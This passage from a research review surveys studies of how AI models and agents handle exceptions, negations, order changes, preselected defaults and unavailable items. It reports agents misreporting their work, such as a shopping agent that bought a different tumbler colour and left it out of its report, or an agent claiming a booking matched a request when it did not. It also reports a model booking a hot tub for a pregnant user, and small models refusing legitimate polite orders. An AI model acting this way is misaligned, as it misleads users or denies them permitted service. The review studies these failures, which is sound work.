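In the test in the last row of the table, GPT-5.5 judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered for it. Adding exceptions and conditions didn't lower its score. GPT-5.5 can evidently apply an exception once someone has matched it to the right rule, and much of its trouble seems to come from doing that matching in a long policy. The invented system remained just as hard either way.

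More reasoning helped with the harder policies. Switching GPT-5.5 from a low reasoning setting to its highest raised its score, which also credits near matches, by 5.5 points on the second policy and 14.5 on the third, but very little on the first. Claude Opus 4.7's exact matches on a sample of the second policy rose from 33.3% to 41.1% when it ran inside a coding agent, where it could work through the policy in steps.

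Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the answer key. Language models wrote the policies and voted on which rules the chatbot had broken. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the votes more than 90% of the time, but even a few wrong labels can lower scores when a model has to get the whole list right. *SafePyramid* also has no human scores for comparison.

Exceptions look far less troublesome in the other study. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) gave 12 models 107 short dilemmas about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. The correct answers, including the exceptions, came from professional standards. For example, doctors must normally tell patients the truth, but medical guidance lets them withhold information that would itself cause serious harm. On average, the models chose the appropriate action 95.9% of the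 time. In the scenarios about exceptions, they missed an applicable exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and invoked an inapplicable one in 1.3%.

The tasks differ in ways that could easily explain the gap. *CONTEXTADAPT* gave models one dilemma at a time and told them to think step by step before deciding. It didn't show them the professional rule, so they had to rely on their training, which probably included a good deal about medical and legal ethics. The models in *SafePyramid* had to apply dozens of unfamiliar rules at once. An ordering agent's task is somewhere in between, since a customer's "unless" is usually short but can't be known in advance.

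The low error rates also rest on only 24 exception scenarios built from a few templates. Models scored 2.5 points lower on exceptions than on ordinary rules, but leaving out a single template could widen that gap to 5.7 points or put exceptions 1.2 points ahead. The three language models that graded the answers were also among the models tested, and no professionals checked the scenarios.

A second experiment shows that raising the stakes can make models abandon a rule that still applies. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in how much was at stake, but never by enough to change what the rule required. In the pairs on medical confidentiality, neither version was serious enough to justify disclosure, yet Gemma 3 27B gave the appropriate answer 92.5% of the time when the stakes were low and only 30.0% when they were high. Ten of the 12 models did worse at high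 stakes. They seem to have treated a more serious situation as grounds for an exception, even though it fell short of the threshold. An agent told to keep a rule "unless it's an emergency" might make the same mistake when something is merely urgent.

### Judging the condition and acting on it

To follow an "unless" instruction, an agent has to judge the condition and then act on that judgment, and it can fail at either step. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) looked for these two steps inside three small open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. They gave the models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number.

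The researchers used activation patching, which copies a model's internal activity from one prompt into another. "The number is greater than 5" and "the answer is dog" normally go together, so a copied signal could represent either. To separate the two, they also wrote prompts with the rule reversed, so that a number above 5 led to "cat".

Suppose the original prompt has the number 8 and the answer "dog". The researchers could copy activity from two other prompts that both lead to "cat":

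| Source of the copied activity | Is the number above 5? | Answer in the source prompt | Answer after copying at layers 21–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, number 3 | No | Cat | Cat |
| Reversed rule, number 8 | Yes | Cat | Dog |

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying activity from one prompt to another at layers 21 and 22 changed the answer only if the condition's truth value differed between the two prompts. These layers therefore carried the condition's truth value rather than the word "cat". From layer 23 onward the pattern reversed, and the copied activity carried the answer word. The researchers repeated the experiment with all three models in six languages. A separate layer for the condition met their strict criterion in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language, and narrowly missed it in the other.

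They didn't find a comparable part for choosing the answer. In each model they found a pattern of activity that reliably swapped "dog" and "cat" but almost never swapped "fox" and "owl". The pattern was tied to particular words and was not a general mechanism for following the correct branch of a rule. Such a mechanism may still exist in a form their methods couldn't detect.

The results don't show which step fails more often, because Thavarasa and Sukumar analysed only cases that the models answered correctly. They also used single conditions without nested exceptions. But *SafePyramid* reports errors that resemble both failures. GPT-5.5 misjudged the condition when it applied the exception about religious freedom. With some conditional rules in the invented system, it seems to have accepted that the condition was met and then drawn the wrong conclusion, reporting the conditional rule as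 broken instead of the rule that the conditional one made stricter. It wrongly listed a conditional rule in about 2% of cases under the ordinary policy and 26% under the invented one.

If larger models also determine whether a condition holds before they choose an action, developers with access to a model's internals could compare that result with the action the model is about to take. Thavarasa and Sukumar suggest using this comparison to catch mismatches, such as an agent that has detected nuts in the dressing but is still about to order the salad.

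## How do changes to an order get lost between the sentence and the system?

An agent that understands "no onions" still has to record it in a form the restaurant's software can use. Small models often make mistakes at this step, and how often depends partly on the format they write in. In one experiment, a model that wrote orders in ordinary words instead of nested brackets made fewer than half as many silent errors. Restaurants already use voice agents on a large scale, but there is little public data on how well they handle changes to an order.

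### Storing "no onions" as data

In *PIZZA*, the collection of orders from the first section, Arkoudas and colleagues write the computer's record of each order as nested brackets. If a customer wants two medium pizzas with "mushrooms, pesto but hold the onions", the record is

`(PIZZAORDER (NUMBER 2) (SIZE MEDIUM) (TOPPING MUSHROOMS) (TOPPING PESTO) (NOT (TOPPING ONIONS)))`

The system's record of an order can list toppings in any sequence, but NOT, which marks an exclusion, must enclose the right part. If a model drops NOT from a request for no onions, the kitchen adds them. The record for a pizza "without the extra cheese" contains `(NOT (COMPLEX_TOPPING (QUANTITY EXTRA) (TOPPING CHEESE)))`, which rules out only the extra portion. If NOT enclosed only `(TOPPING CHEESE)`, the customer would get no cheese at all.

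The 2,456,446 training orders come from a grammar, a set of rules that generates sentences along with their records. People wrote the 1,357 test orders and another 348 for development. Of these 1,705 orders, 1,264 are paraphrases of generated ones, and crowd workers invented the rest. Arkoudas and colleagues kept an invented order only if two annotators agreed on its meaning. They also dropped orders that one of their notations couldn't express, such as an order for three pizzas, "one with peppers and the others with ham". The test is therefore probably easier than taking orders at a real counter. Even so, a program that applied the grammar directly got only 68% of the test orders right, partly because people phrased toppings, sizes and negations in ways its rules didn't cover.

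### Six ways to write one order

Ahmed and colleagues used *PIZZA* to test whether the output format affects how many mistakes a model makes. They trained two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and LFM2.5-350M, to write orders in six formats that carry exactly the same information. They used five training pool sizes and ran each combination five times, for a total of 300 training runs.

Every test order has one of the four outcomes from the first section: correct, silently wrong, unreadable or refused. An unreadable output breaks its format's rules, and a refusal is a short mark, such as "?", in place of an order.

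These results are for Qwen with the full training pool. The last column shows how many of all test orders had a silent error in which the model added, lost or misplaced a negation. Ahmed and colleagues give the figures for nested brackets and plain words, and the other four follow from their breakdown of errors.

| Format | Correct | Silently wrong | Unreadable | Refused | Silent negation errors |
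|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| JSON, a common data format | 81.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Brackets with one-letter labels | 75.2% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Labelled pairs (`extra=cheese`) | 85.9% | 11.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| Symbols (`+cheese`) | 79.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| Plain words (`extra cheese`) | 87.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 0.2% |

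Plain words produced the fewest silent errors on the smaller model too, at 10.0% compared with 17.9% for nested brackets. The gap between these two formats was statistically significant for both models at every training pool size, so a more varied set of training orders did not remove it.

But plain words made Qwen's mistakes visible more often than they prevented them. Compared with nested brackets, they reduced silent errors by 5.8 percentage points but increased correct orders by only 1.7 points, which was not a significant difference. Unreadable output, which rose from 0.6% to 4.6%, accounts for most of the rest of the drop in silent errors. A restaurant would still prefer an unreadable order to a silent error, because it can ask the customer to repeat the order.

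### Why plain words helped

Ahmed and colleagues' explanation is that the plain-words format records a negation much as customers say it. When a customer says "no onions", the model writes `no onions`. In the other formats, the model has to translate the "no" into a NOT label or a symbol such as an exclamation mark.

Qwen got 7.8 percentage points more orders right with the plain-words format than with the symbol format. Both formats have the same structure and take about 11 tokens per order, so length doesn't explain the difference. Shortening the labels in the bracketed format to single letters even made Qwen much less accurate.

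The paper's breakdown only partly supports its conclusion that plain words roughly halved silent errors "mostly by getting negation right". When plain words replaced symbols, negation accounted for about 60% of the drop in Qwen's silent errors and nearly all of the drop on the smaller model. When they replaced nested brackets, it accounted for only about 30% on Qwen and 38% on the smaller model. The largest part of Qwen's improvement over brackets came from swapping one value for another less often.

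The breakdown also covers only silent errors, so some of the missing negation errors may have become unreadable orders. No run changed the negation marker alone. A version of the symbol format that replaced the exclamation mark with "no" and kept the other symbols would test the explanation directly.

With plain words, the most common silent error was the wrong number of pizzas or drinks. In Ahmed and colleagues' browser demonstration of the same system, an order for two pizzas became one pizza with "small" as a topping.

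### Why valid output can still be wrong

Developers can prevent unreadable output with constrained decoding. Before the model chooses each token, a program removes every token that would break the format. *Cross-TOP* (Guenon des Mesnards, Rubino and colleagues, 2022) used this method for orders from several restaurants. After the label `SIZE`, for example, its model could write "large" but not "coke".

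On a burger menu that the model had not trained on, the constraint raised the share of correct orders from 53.0% to 73.3%. But when the researchers inspected a sample of outputs that the constraint had changed, only 60% of the burger orders and a third of the coffee orders had become completely correct. The others were still wrong, but they were now in a valid format, so no format check could detect the errors.

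A constraint has to allow both `(TOPPING ONIONS)` and `(NOT (TOPPING ONIONS))`, because both are valid. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the constraint leaves already valid outputs unchanged because it allows every token in them, so every silent error remains.

For Qwen, forcing valid output in the bracketed format could correct at most the 0.6% of orders that were unreadable, and the 10.3% that were silently wrong would remain. In the plain-words format, it would turn the 4.6% of orders that were unreadable into correct orders, refusals or new silent errors. The silent error rate would then be between 4.5% and 9.1%, so forcing valid output could remove most of the plain-words format's advantage.

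### "Wait, no cheese"

*PIZZA* contains no self-corrections, so Ahmed and colleagues made their own. They changed the records of generated orders, then added a matching spoken correction to the end of each sentence. The corrections included swapped toppings, new sizes, cancelled items and complete restarts. They also included decoys, in which a phrase that usually signals a correction changed nothing. The training data contained about one order with a correction for every ten ordinary orders.

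The researchers kept a quarter of the signal phrases out of training and used them in 600 test orders. The ranges below cover the six formats.

| Result with unfamiliar phrasing | Qwen3.5-0.8B | LFM2.5-350M |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the correction | 80–88% | 72–78% |
| Got the whole order right | 63–75% | 49–63% |

Both models got the most orders completely right with plain words, though Qwen applied the correction itself slightly more often with three other formats. Even with plain words, Qwen got only 75.3% of corrected orders completely right, compared with 87.5% of ordinary ones.

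Qwen also did 5 to 9 points better with phrases from its training than with new ones, so it had partly learned those phrases rather than how corrections work in general. All 60 models trained on the full pool correctly handled the order from the first section, which had earlier come out with both cheese and no cheese. This is weaker evidence than the 600 test orders, because the researchers already knew about this failure when they designed the training.

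Real speech may be harder still, because people often change their minds halfway through a sentence and then carry on, whereas the artificial corrections follow a finished order. None of the human-written test orders contains a self-correction, so the experiment can't measure how much difference this makes.

### Refusing polite customers

A model trained only on orders tends to treat other messages as orders too. Ahmed and colleagues found that one such model interpreted "hehe hehe" as an order for a pizza. To prevent this, they made 30% of the training data messages that the models should reject, such as small talk, gibberish and requests for dishes that aren't on the menu. The models had to reject the entire message if any part of it was not an order for something on the menu.

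They learned to refuse 96–99% of such messages even when the vocabulary was new. But Qwen refused 2.1–5.4% of the real test orders, depending on the format, and the smaller model refused 6.3–10.1%. Many of these orders came with greetings, thanks or a story about a party. With plain words, Qwen refused 6.1% of orders containing a greeting, "please" or "thanks", and 2.6% of the others.

Almost all the refused orders contained a word that the training grammar never used. So did 81% of the orders the models answered, so an unfamiliar word made a refusal more likely but usually didn't cause one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest training on messages that sound more like real people, or relaxing the rule, but tested neither.

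### Do the results apply to larger models?

We can infer little about large general models from these error rates, because Ahmed and colleagues trained two very small models for a single task with a limited menu. They acknowledge that the effect of the format may shrink in larger models. This seems likely, since larger models did better on most of the negation tests in earlier sections. A large model has probably also seen far more JSON than these two, which should make the translation easier.

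Some evidence suggests that the effect isn't limited to tiny models. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Shin and colleagues used a general language model without training it further. The model did better when it wrote a restricted form of ordinary English, which a program then converted into a record, than when it wrote the record directly. That model is now old, so the result doesn't show how much the format matters for current ones.

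Larger models also make silent errors. In Li's restaurant study, the model that put avocado in both vegan bowls had 30 billion parameters. The argument about constrained decoding applies to models of any size, because it depends only on the fact that a wrong order can be valid.

### Accuracy at the drive-thru

Voice agents now take many restaurant orders. Taco Bell uses them at more than 890 drive-thrus, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). The burger chain Checkers & Rally's takes 1.1 million orders a month this way, and PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that employees now have to step in half as often as in January. The rate at which employees step in doesn't measure how accurate the orders are, because nobody steps in when an error goes unnoticed.

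The closest thing to an independent measurement comes from Intouch Insight, a company that sends anonymous shoppers to restaurants. For its *Emerging Experiences* study (2025), shoppers made 120 visits to drive-thrus with voice AI in January 2025 and were told to customise every order. They received the correct order 83% of the time, compared with 89% in the company's 2024 study of orders taken by employees, which covered a different set of chains. Failed customisations caused 65% of the errors at the AI locations, so they affected about 11% of orders there.

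A second round that summer, in Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025), gave nearly the same result. Accuracy was again 83%, and customisation caused 62% of the errors. When the AI took the whole order, 81% of orders were correct, compared with 95% when an employee took over partway through. The 95% figure is based on only about 25 orders, but it is striking because employees mostly took over when the AI was already struggling with a customisation or a question.

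The newest results are better. Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) reports 90.8% accuracy for 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's in June and July 2026, slightly above the 89.3% in its main study of 13 chains. However, the AI took part in only 92 of the 120 visits, and the 90.8% seems to include the 28 orders taken entirely by employees, because it matches 109 correct orders out of 120. Even if all 11 errors happened when the AI was involved, its accuracy would be 88%. That is higher than a year earlier, but with so few visits the difference could be due to chance.

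These figures also describe the food customers received, so they include kitchen mistakes and leave out any mistakes that employees corrected in time. The published 2026 results give no separate accuracy for modified orders, so the nearest public figure is from the January 2025 study, which is almost two years old. Changes to an order evidently still go wrong. One shopper in 2026 asked for chili instead of fries with a combo meal, but the AI kept the default fries and added the chili, and the shopper paid for an extra side.

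## What do agents do when the usual option is changed or unavailable?

Agents usually carry out the operation a user asked for, such as booking a table, but often get the details wrong when the usual choice no longer applies. They rarely ask about details that only the user knows, and they tend to keep whatever the software has already filled in. They ask more often when an item has run out, though an agent may still buy something else without telling the user.

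Agents need to respond differently to a changed request, a preselected option and an unavailable item. If a customer who nearly always orders fries asks for a salad today, the agent should follow that request rather than the habit. If the app selected a large drink before the customer chose anything, the agent shouldn't mistake that selection for the customer's wish. If the salad has sold out, the agent needs to know whether the customer would accept something else.

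### A phone whose owner has habits

*iPrefBench* (Ning et al., October 2026) provides the broadest evidence. Its 130 tasks run on a fictional user's simulated iPhone, which has 26 mock apps. The agent receives a log of 3,051 actions that the user, Jordan Avery, has taken on the phone, such as restaurant bookings, orders and messages.

Every task leaves out some details. As with the "usual restaurant" request in the first section, the agent can work out some of them from the log, and only Jordan knows the others. The agent can send Jordan a question at any time, and its instructions are to ask rather than guess when a detail matters and the log doesn't settle it. Claude Sonnet 5 plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks.

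A task counts as a success only if the agent performs every required operation and makes every choice as Jordan would want.

| Agent | Required operations | Choices the log settles | Choices only the user knows | Whole tasks | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 47.7% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 39.2% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 36.2% | 0.20 |
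| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 36.2% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 31.5% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 30.0% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 26.2% | 0.21 |

All seven agents were better at operating the apps than at choosing what Jordan wanted, and they were worst at choices that required asking Jordan a question. Tasks contained an average of 0.89 details that only Jordan knew, but even Opus 5 asked only 0.35 questions per task. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked 11 questions across all 130 tasks combined. The agents' questions were nearly always clear and easy to answer, so their main weakness was deciding when to ask.

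Kimi K3 asked about only 15.9% of the details that only Jordan knew, yet got 39.3% of those choices right, so some of its correct choices must have come from guesses or from pre-filled values that happened to be correct.

Language models judged the results, but human annotators agreed with them on whether a task had succeeded in 97% of the runs they checked.

### Silent guesses and silent defaults

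Ning and colleagues read all 79 failed runs of Sonnet 5 and all 96 of Qwen3.8-27B. At least 84% of each agent's failures included a wrong or overlooked personal choice, and two kinds of error involved details the agent should have asked about.

In a silent guess, the agent identifies a missing detail but fills it in without asking the user. For example, Jordan asked for a ride "with friends", and the agent assumed a group of at most four. There were five people, so the car it booked was one seat short. Qwen's written reasoning often included the option of asking the user, followed by arguments for guessing instead.

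In a silent default, the agent doesn't treat a detail as something it needs to decide, and submits the app's pre-filled value unchanged. For example, when Jordan wanted a round trip for "a few days coming up", an agent booked the dates the app already showed.

In one restaurant booking, an agent missed several details. Jordan was "in the mood for Japanese this time" and wanted a table for three at 7:30. The agent chose a suitable restaurant but kept the app's party size of two and took the first free slot, at 7:00. It then noted that everything matched the request. It also left the seating preference blank, although Jordan usually sits at the bar in restaurants of that kind, and asking for a different cuisine didn't change that.

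### When the user departs from a habit

In 11 of the tasks, the request contradicts what Jordan normally does. For example, someone who usually takes cheap rides may ask for a premium one for a special trip. In another 10, the habit has recently changed. Jordan used to run in the morning but had switched to cycling over the past month, and an agent asked to record "my usual morning workout" started recording a run.

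In both groups, agents made fewer correct personal choices, such as which class of car to book, than they did across the whole benchmark. Their scores for the required operations, such as booking the ride, showed no comparable drop.

These groups are too small to measure the effect precisely, since a single task changes an agent's success rate by 9 or 10 points. Ning and colleagues also compared these tasks with the whole benchmark, not with the same tasks without the contradiction, so they may have been harder in other ways.

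*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) includes a paired test that would settle this. After the agent's first action, the user adds a new requirement in one version and repeats an old one in the other. Both versions interrupt the agent with a message of the same form, so a difference in success should come from the new requirement.

By 2023, agents could adapt a known routine if the user spelled out the changes. In *Open-Ended Instructable Embodied Agents with Memory-Augmented Large Language Models*, Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave a household agent a memory of its user's routines, then asked for variations, such as a "Dax sandwich" with one slice of tomato, two lettuce leaves and an added slice of bread. The agent wrote the correct plan for 37 of 40 requests, including 9 of the 10 with three changes.

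This test covered only the agent's plans. When the agent had to carry out complete household tasks in unfamiliar simulated rooms, it succeeded 13.7% of the time. The variations were also easier to recognise than those on Jordan's phone, because the user named both the routine and the changes in one sentence.

Changes are harder to handle when they affect earlier choices. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping assistants on simulated customers who revised budgets, overrode old preferences and rejected suggestions. If a customer is buying several kitchen appliances that have to fit together, a smaller budget may rule out items the assistant has already chosen. Sessions that involved replanning such a set succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 72% for sessions with a single, clearly described item. Part of that gap is probably because buying a set is harder even when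 the request doesn't change.

Yang and colleagues built an assistant that keeps a separate record of the customer's current requirements and the items they have rejected. When a requirement changes, the record marks the choices that depended on it as out of date. The complete assistant succeeded in 82% of sessions. Removing the record lowered this to 61%, a larger drop than removing any of the three other added parts caused. An agent that relies only on the conversation has to work out at every turn which of its earlier choices still hold.

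### Options the software has already selected

Online shops often preselect an extra, such as a protection plan or a subscription, because customers who overlook it will pay for it. Researchers call designs that steer people against their interests dark patterns. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) inserted nine kinds of dark patterns into 55 real websites and observed how agents and 29 people dealt with them.

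In one example, the page had preselected "Add Refresh+ for $99.99/yr", and a shopper avoided the pattern only by switching to "No, thanks". Another pattern, trick wording, used confusing phrases such as double negatives. One page offered the buttons "I want no notification" and "I do not want no notification", and the shopper had to choose the first.

| Who was shopping | Avoided the preselected option | Avoided the trick wording |
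|---|---|---|
| People | 44.1% | 46.7% |
| Browser Use with GPT-5 | 36.7% | 42.9% |
| Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 52.3% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 24.1% | 44.1% |
| Anthropic's Computer Use with Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.8% | 34.1% |
| Browser Use with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 51.2% |

The agents did worse than people on preselected options, but each rate comes from only about 30 attempts and none of the differences between individual shoppers was statistically significant. The people were also young, well educated and used to shopping online. With trick wording, neither people nor agents did much better than random guessing between two buttons.

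By contrast, when a design only made the unwanted button more prominent, people and agents avoided it at least 95% of the time. Shoppers have to click something on those pages, so they have a reason to compare the buttons, whereas a preselected extra goes into the basket if they do nothing. Several participants told Guo and colleagues that they clicked through such pages by reflex, without reading them.

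*SusBench* mostly measures what agents do when the user hasn't mentioned extras, judging by the sample tasks that Guo and colleagues published, which specify what to buy without ruling anything out. One task includes an instruction to keep all other options at their defaults, so if that page contained a preselected extra, an agent that left it in place would have been following the instruction. The low rates therefore don't show whether agents would clear the box if the user said "no extras".

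The agents in *SusBench* used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer models are also susceptible. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents each pick one product from each of six categories in a simulated grocery shop. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some agents saw an ordinary shop, some saw preselected products and others saw cues about what other people choose.

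Preselection changed what the agents bought. This is stronger evidence than *SusBench* provides, because the ordinary shop shows what agents would have chosen anyway. Raising reasoning from none to high weakened the effect, mainly in the larger models, but also made agents more responsive to other people's choices, mainly in the smaller models. Halimeh and colleagues therefore conclude that reasoning changes which designs influence an agent without making it more robust overall.

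Accepting a default is often harmless in everyday life because designers tend to pre-fill common choices. It is more likely to be wrong on Jordan's phone because, where possible, the reviewers of *iPrefBench* chose intended values that differed from the pre-filled ones, so that an agent couldn't succeed by leaving them alone. The scores therefore show whether agents notice an open choice, but they probably overstate how often silently accepting a default would disappoint a real user.

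### When the wanted item is missing

In 13 of the *iPrefBench* tasks, the option Jordan prefers is unavailable. The agent should notice this and tell Jordan. It should then choose a replacement Jordan would accept, or stop if there isn't one.

Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions in these tasks, and all seven made more correct choices where only Jordan knew the answer. Ning and colleagues conclude that agents respond better to an obvious obstacle than to a gap they have to recognise for themselves. This is plausible, because an empty search result interrupts the task, while a pre-filled date lets the agent carry on. But 13 tasks is again a small sample, and the seven agents averaged only about 0.2 questions per task overall, so 2.3 times as many is about one question for every two tasks.

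In one failure, the agent placed an order without asking the user about the colour. Jordan wanted to reorder an insulated tumbler, and the agent correctly found the model and colour of the old one, which was cream. On the shop's page, it noticed that cream might be out of stock and that a colour called Rose Quartz was selected. It tapped "Buy Now" to see what would happen, then placed the order. It told Jordan that it had reordered the tumbler and gave the model and size, but not the colour.

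Jordan would have accepted black. The agent noticed the problem but bought the colour that was already selected on the page. Nothing in its message was false, but Jordan would learn about the change only when the parcel arrived.

Another agent kept looking for a missing item instead of choosing a substitute. Jordan asked for the ribeye steak from a previous Costco order, and the agent tried ten different searches, browsed the meat section twice and went back to the old order. It reached the limit of 50 steps with an empty basket. A New York strip steak from another of Jordan's usual shops would have been acceptable.

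The instructions may have encouraged this. They told agents to stop only when they had fully completed the goal, and to keep trying other approaches if their actions weren't working. An agent that followed them literally would have trouble giving up on an unavailable steak. But stopping is sometimes correct. In 12% of *SovereignPA-Bench*'s test situations, for instance, nothing suitable is available within the budget, and the agent should book nothing and say so.

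In a third case, an agent restocking Jordan's groceries couldn't find the orange chicken Jordan had bought in every previous order from that shop. It considered searching for other chicken products, then moved on to the gnocchi. It completed the order without the orange chicken or the grilled strips Jordan would have accepted instead.

A fair score has to separate these outcomes. *AgentHeal* (2026) tests agents that can't reach a web page they need. It distinguishes an agent that uses another version of a document and says so from one that presents that version as the original. It also marks an agent down for giving up when an acceptable alternative was available. By these standards, the empty basket and the unreported colour change would both be failures, though only the second would mislead the user.

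In three runs from *SEAM*, the same model, DeepSeek-1017, handled a booking task in three different ways. The task was to book a hot tub session at 40 °C for a woman who, according to notes the agent could find, was 22 weeks pregnant. Without reasoning, the model booked the session and reported that it was done. In one run with high reasoning, it booked a 32 °C pool instead and began its report with "One change". In the other, it stopped before booking and offered the user three ways to proceed. These examples are hand-picked, and the notes weren't in the same place each time, so the runs can't show that reasoning caused the difference.

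Telling the user afterwards is better than saying nothing, but it doesn't always fix a bad substitution. If the tumbler agent had mentioned the colour, Jordan could have cancelled the order or returned the tumbler. Asking before the purchase would have got Jordan the black one without a cancellation or return.

### Asking before starting

Ning and colleagues also tested whether agents do better if they have to look for open questions first. Before using the phone, the agent compared the request with the log, listed the details it couldn't settle and asked Jordan about them.

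| | Sonnet 5, as before | Sonnet 5, asking first | Qwen3.8-27B, as before | Qwen3.8-27B, asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Choices only the user knows | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Recall of questions | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision of questions | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

Here,

recall = needed details the agent asked about / all needed details,

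precision = needed details the agent asked about / all requests for information.

Repeated requests and requests for details the log already settles lower the precision.

Both agents completed many more tasks, and nearly all of the improvement came from the choices that only Jordan knew. Sonnet 5's score on the choices that could be settled from the log barely changed, from 74.2% to 73.9%. The original instructions already included asking, so the gain seems to come from making agents search for open details as a separate step.

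After the change, both models asked many more unnecessary questions but completed more tasks. The 130 tasks contained about 116 details that only Jordan knew, so Sonnet 5's recall and precision imply that it asked about 20 unnecessary questions before the change and about 130 after it, or about one per task. It completed 19 more tasks. Qwen went from about 10 unnecessary questions to about 50 and completed 12 more tasks.

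Whether that is a good trade depends on the task. Most people would put up with an extra question before an agent buys plane tickets, but probably not every time it orders coffee. Users may also welcome some of the "unnecessary" requests, such as a chance to confirm even a well-established habit before an expensive purchase.

When agents were given more of the log, they asked fewer needless questions, but Qwen's recall fell from 33.6% with no log to 21.2% with the full one. A long history helps an agent infer habits, but it can also lead it to guess at things it can't determine from that history.

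Questions at the start also can't cover everything. Neither Jordan nor the agent knew that the cream tumbler was unavailable before the shop's page was opened. The agent could ask in advance which substitutes Jordan would accept, but asking about every item on a shopping list would be tedious.

### Planning around a ban

Agents learn about many limits only after they have proposed something. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. An agent that suggests ironing might learn that there is no iron at home. If it then suggests another hot appliance, it might learn that the user is worried about tools that generate high heat. The agent has to keep revising its plan without breaking any limit it has already learned about.

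At the middle level of difficulty, each task averages about 20 hidden limits on the available tools and 22 hidden objections from the user. The agent encounters a limit or objection only when one of its plans violates it. The agent succeeds only if its final plan respects every limit and objection and language models acting as judges rate the plan feasible, physically plausible, effective and safe.

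| Model | Final plan broke no limit | Final plan was also good enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.58% | 67.75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.34% | 61.89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.23% | 43.32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.21% | 34.53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.71% | 29.32% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.13% | 17.92% |

Most of these models' failures were plans that obeyed every limit but wouldn't have worked well. Gemini 3.1 Pro respected the limits slightly more often than GPT-5 but succeeded about half as often. It was better at removing the banned tool from its plan than at finding a good replacement.

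Models sometimes returned to a tool or method they had just learned was ruled out. Across the ten models tested, 17.9% of attempts ended early because two plans in a row ran into only limits the model already knew about. To find out whether the models had lost track of the limits, Liu and colleagues repeated the full list at every turn. This raised the share of plans that broke no limit by about 5 to 15 percentage points, but it raised overall success by less than 3 points for three of the four models in this test.

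When the researchers pointed out quality problems in a permitted plan and let the models revise it, success rose by about 10 points. But the share of plans that respected all the limits fell by about 20 points for two commercial models and 40 for two open ones. While fixing the quality problems, the models brought back things the user had already ruled out.

Agents had more trouble with the user's objections than with missing tools. The objections were broader and slightly more numerous. A missing iron rules out only the iron, while an objection to high heat also rules out the steamer and the hair dryer. The difference therefore doesn't mean that models give less weight to users' wishes.

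The absolute scores are a poor guide to how agents handle ordinary requests, which rarely come with 40 hidden restrictions. The tasks also come from a set of puzzles about improvising with household objects, and the agents wrote plans that no robot carried out.

### What a "yes" confirms

Many systems ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. This protects the user only if they notice when the proposed action differs from what they wanted. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reports a case that shows how approval can fail.

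A participant in a customer-service study played a shopper who had bought the wrong wireless earbud. The written task was to exchange it only for another earbud from the same order, choosing the cheapest one whose water resistance matched the rest. But the participant didn't mention the order and told the agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, to "pick the cheapest option". The agent proposed the cheapest suitable earbud in the catalogue, at $226.49, instead of the correct one from the order, at $232.49. The participant answered "yes", and the agent made the wrong exchange.

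The agent did what the participant had approved. The approval couldn't restore the missing condition because the participant was checking the proposal against the same shortened request it was based on.

Kantharuban and Mueller replayed the task with language models as the shopper, and the confirmation step worked better in some replays than in others. One simulated shopper received the same wrong proposal, rejected it and asked for the cheapest earbud already in the order. In two other replays, the agent listed both earbuds and said which one was in the order. One of those shoppers chose correctly, but the other picked the cheaper earbud from outside the order, despite having stated the restriction at the start.

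These are single conversations, and the simulated shopper who chose wrongly got the right earbud in two further attempts. The conversations show that asking for confirmation can catch a condition that was lost from the request, especially if the confirmation displays the relevant difference, but that a "yes" is weak evidence that the action matches the original request.

A real shopper might also have been happy to save $6. An agent can't always tell from the conversation alone whether a user has forgotten a condition or dropped it on purpose, as in a self-correction. If the condition appeared earlier in the conversation, the agent could ask whether the replacement still has to come from the same order.

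## How much do these errors reduce the share of tasks done correctly?

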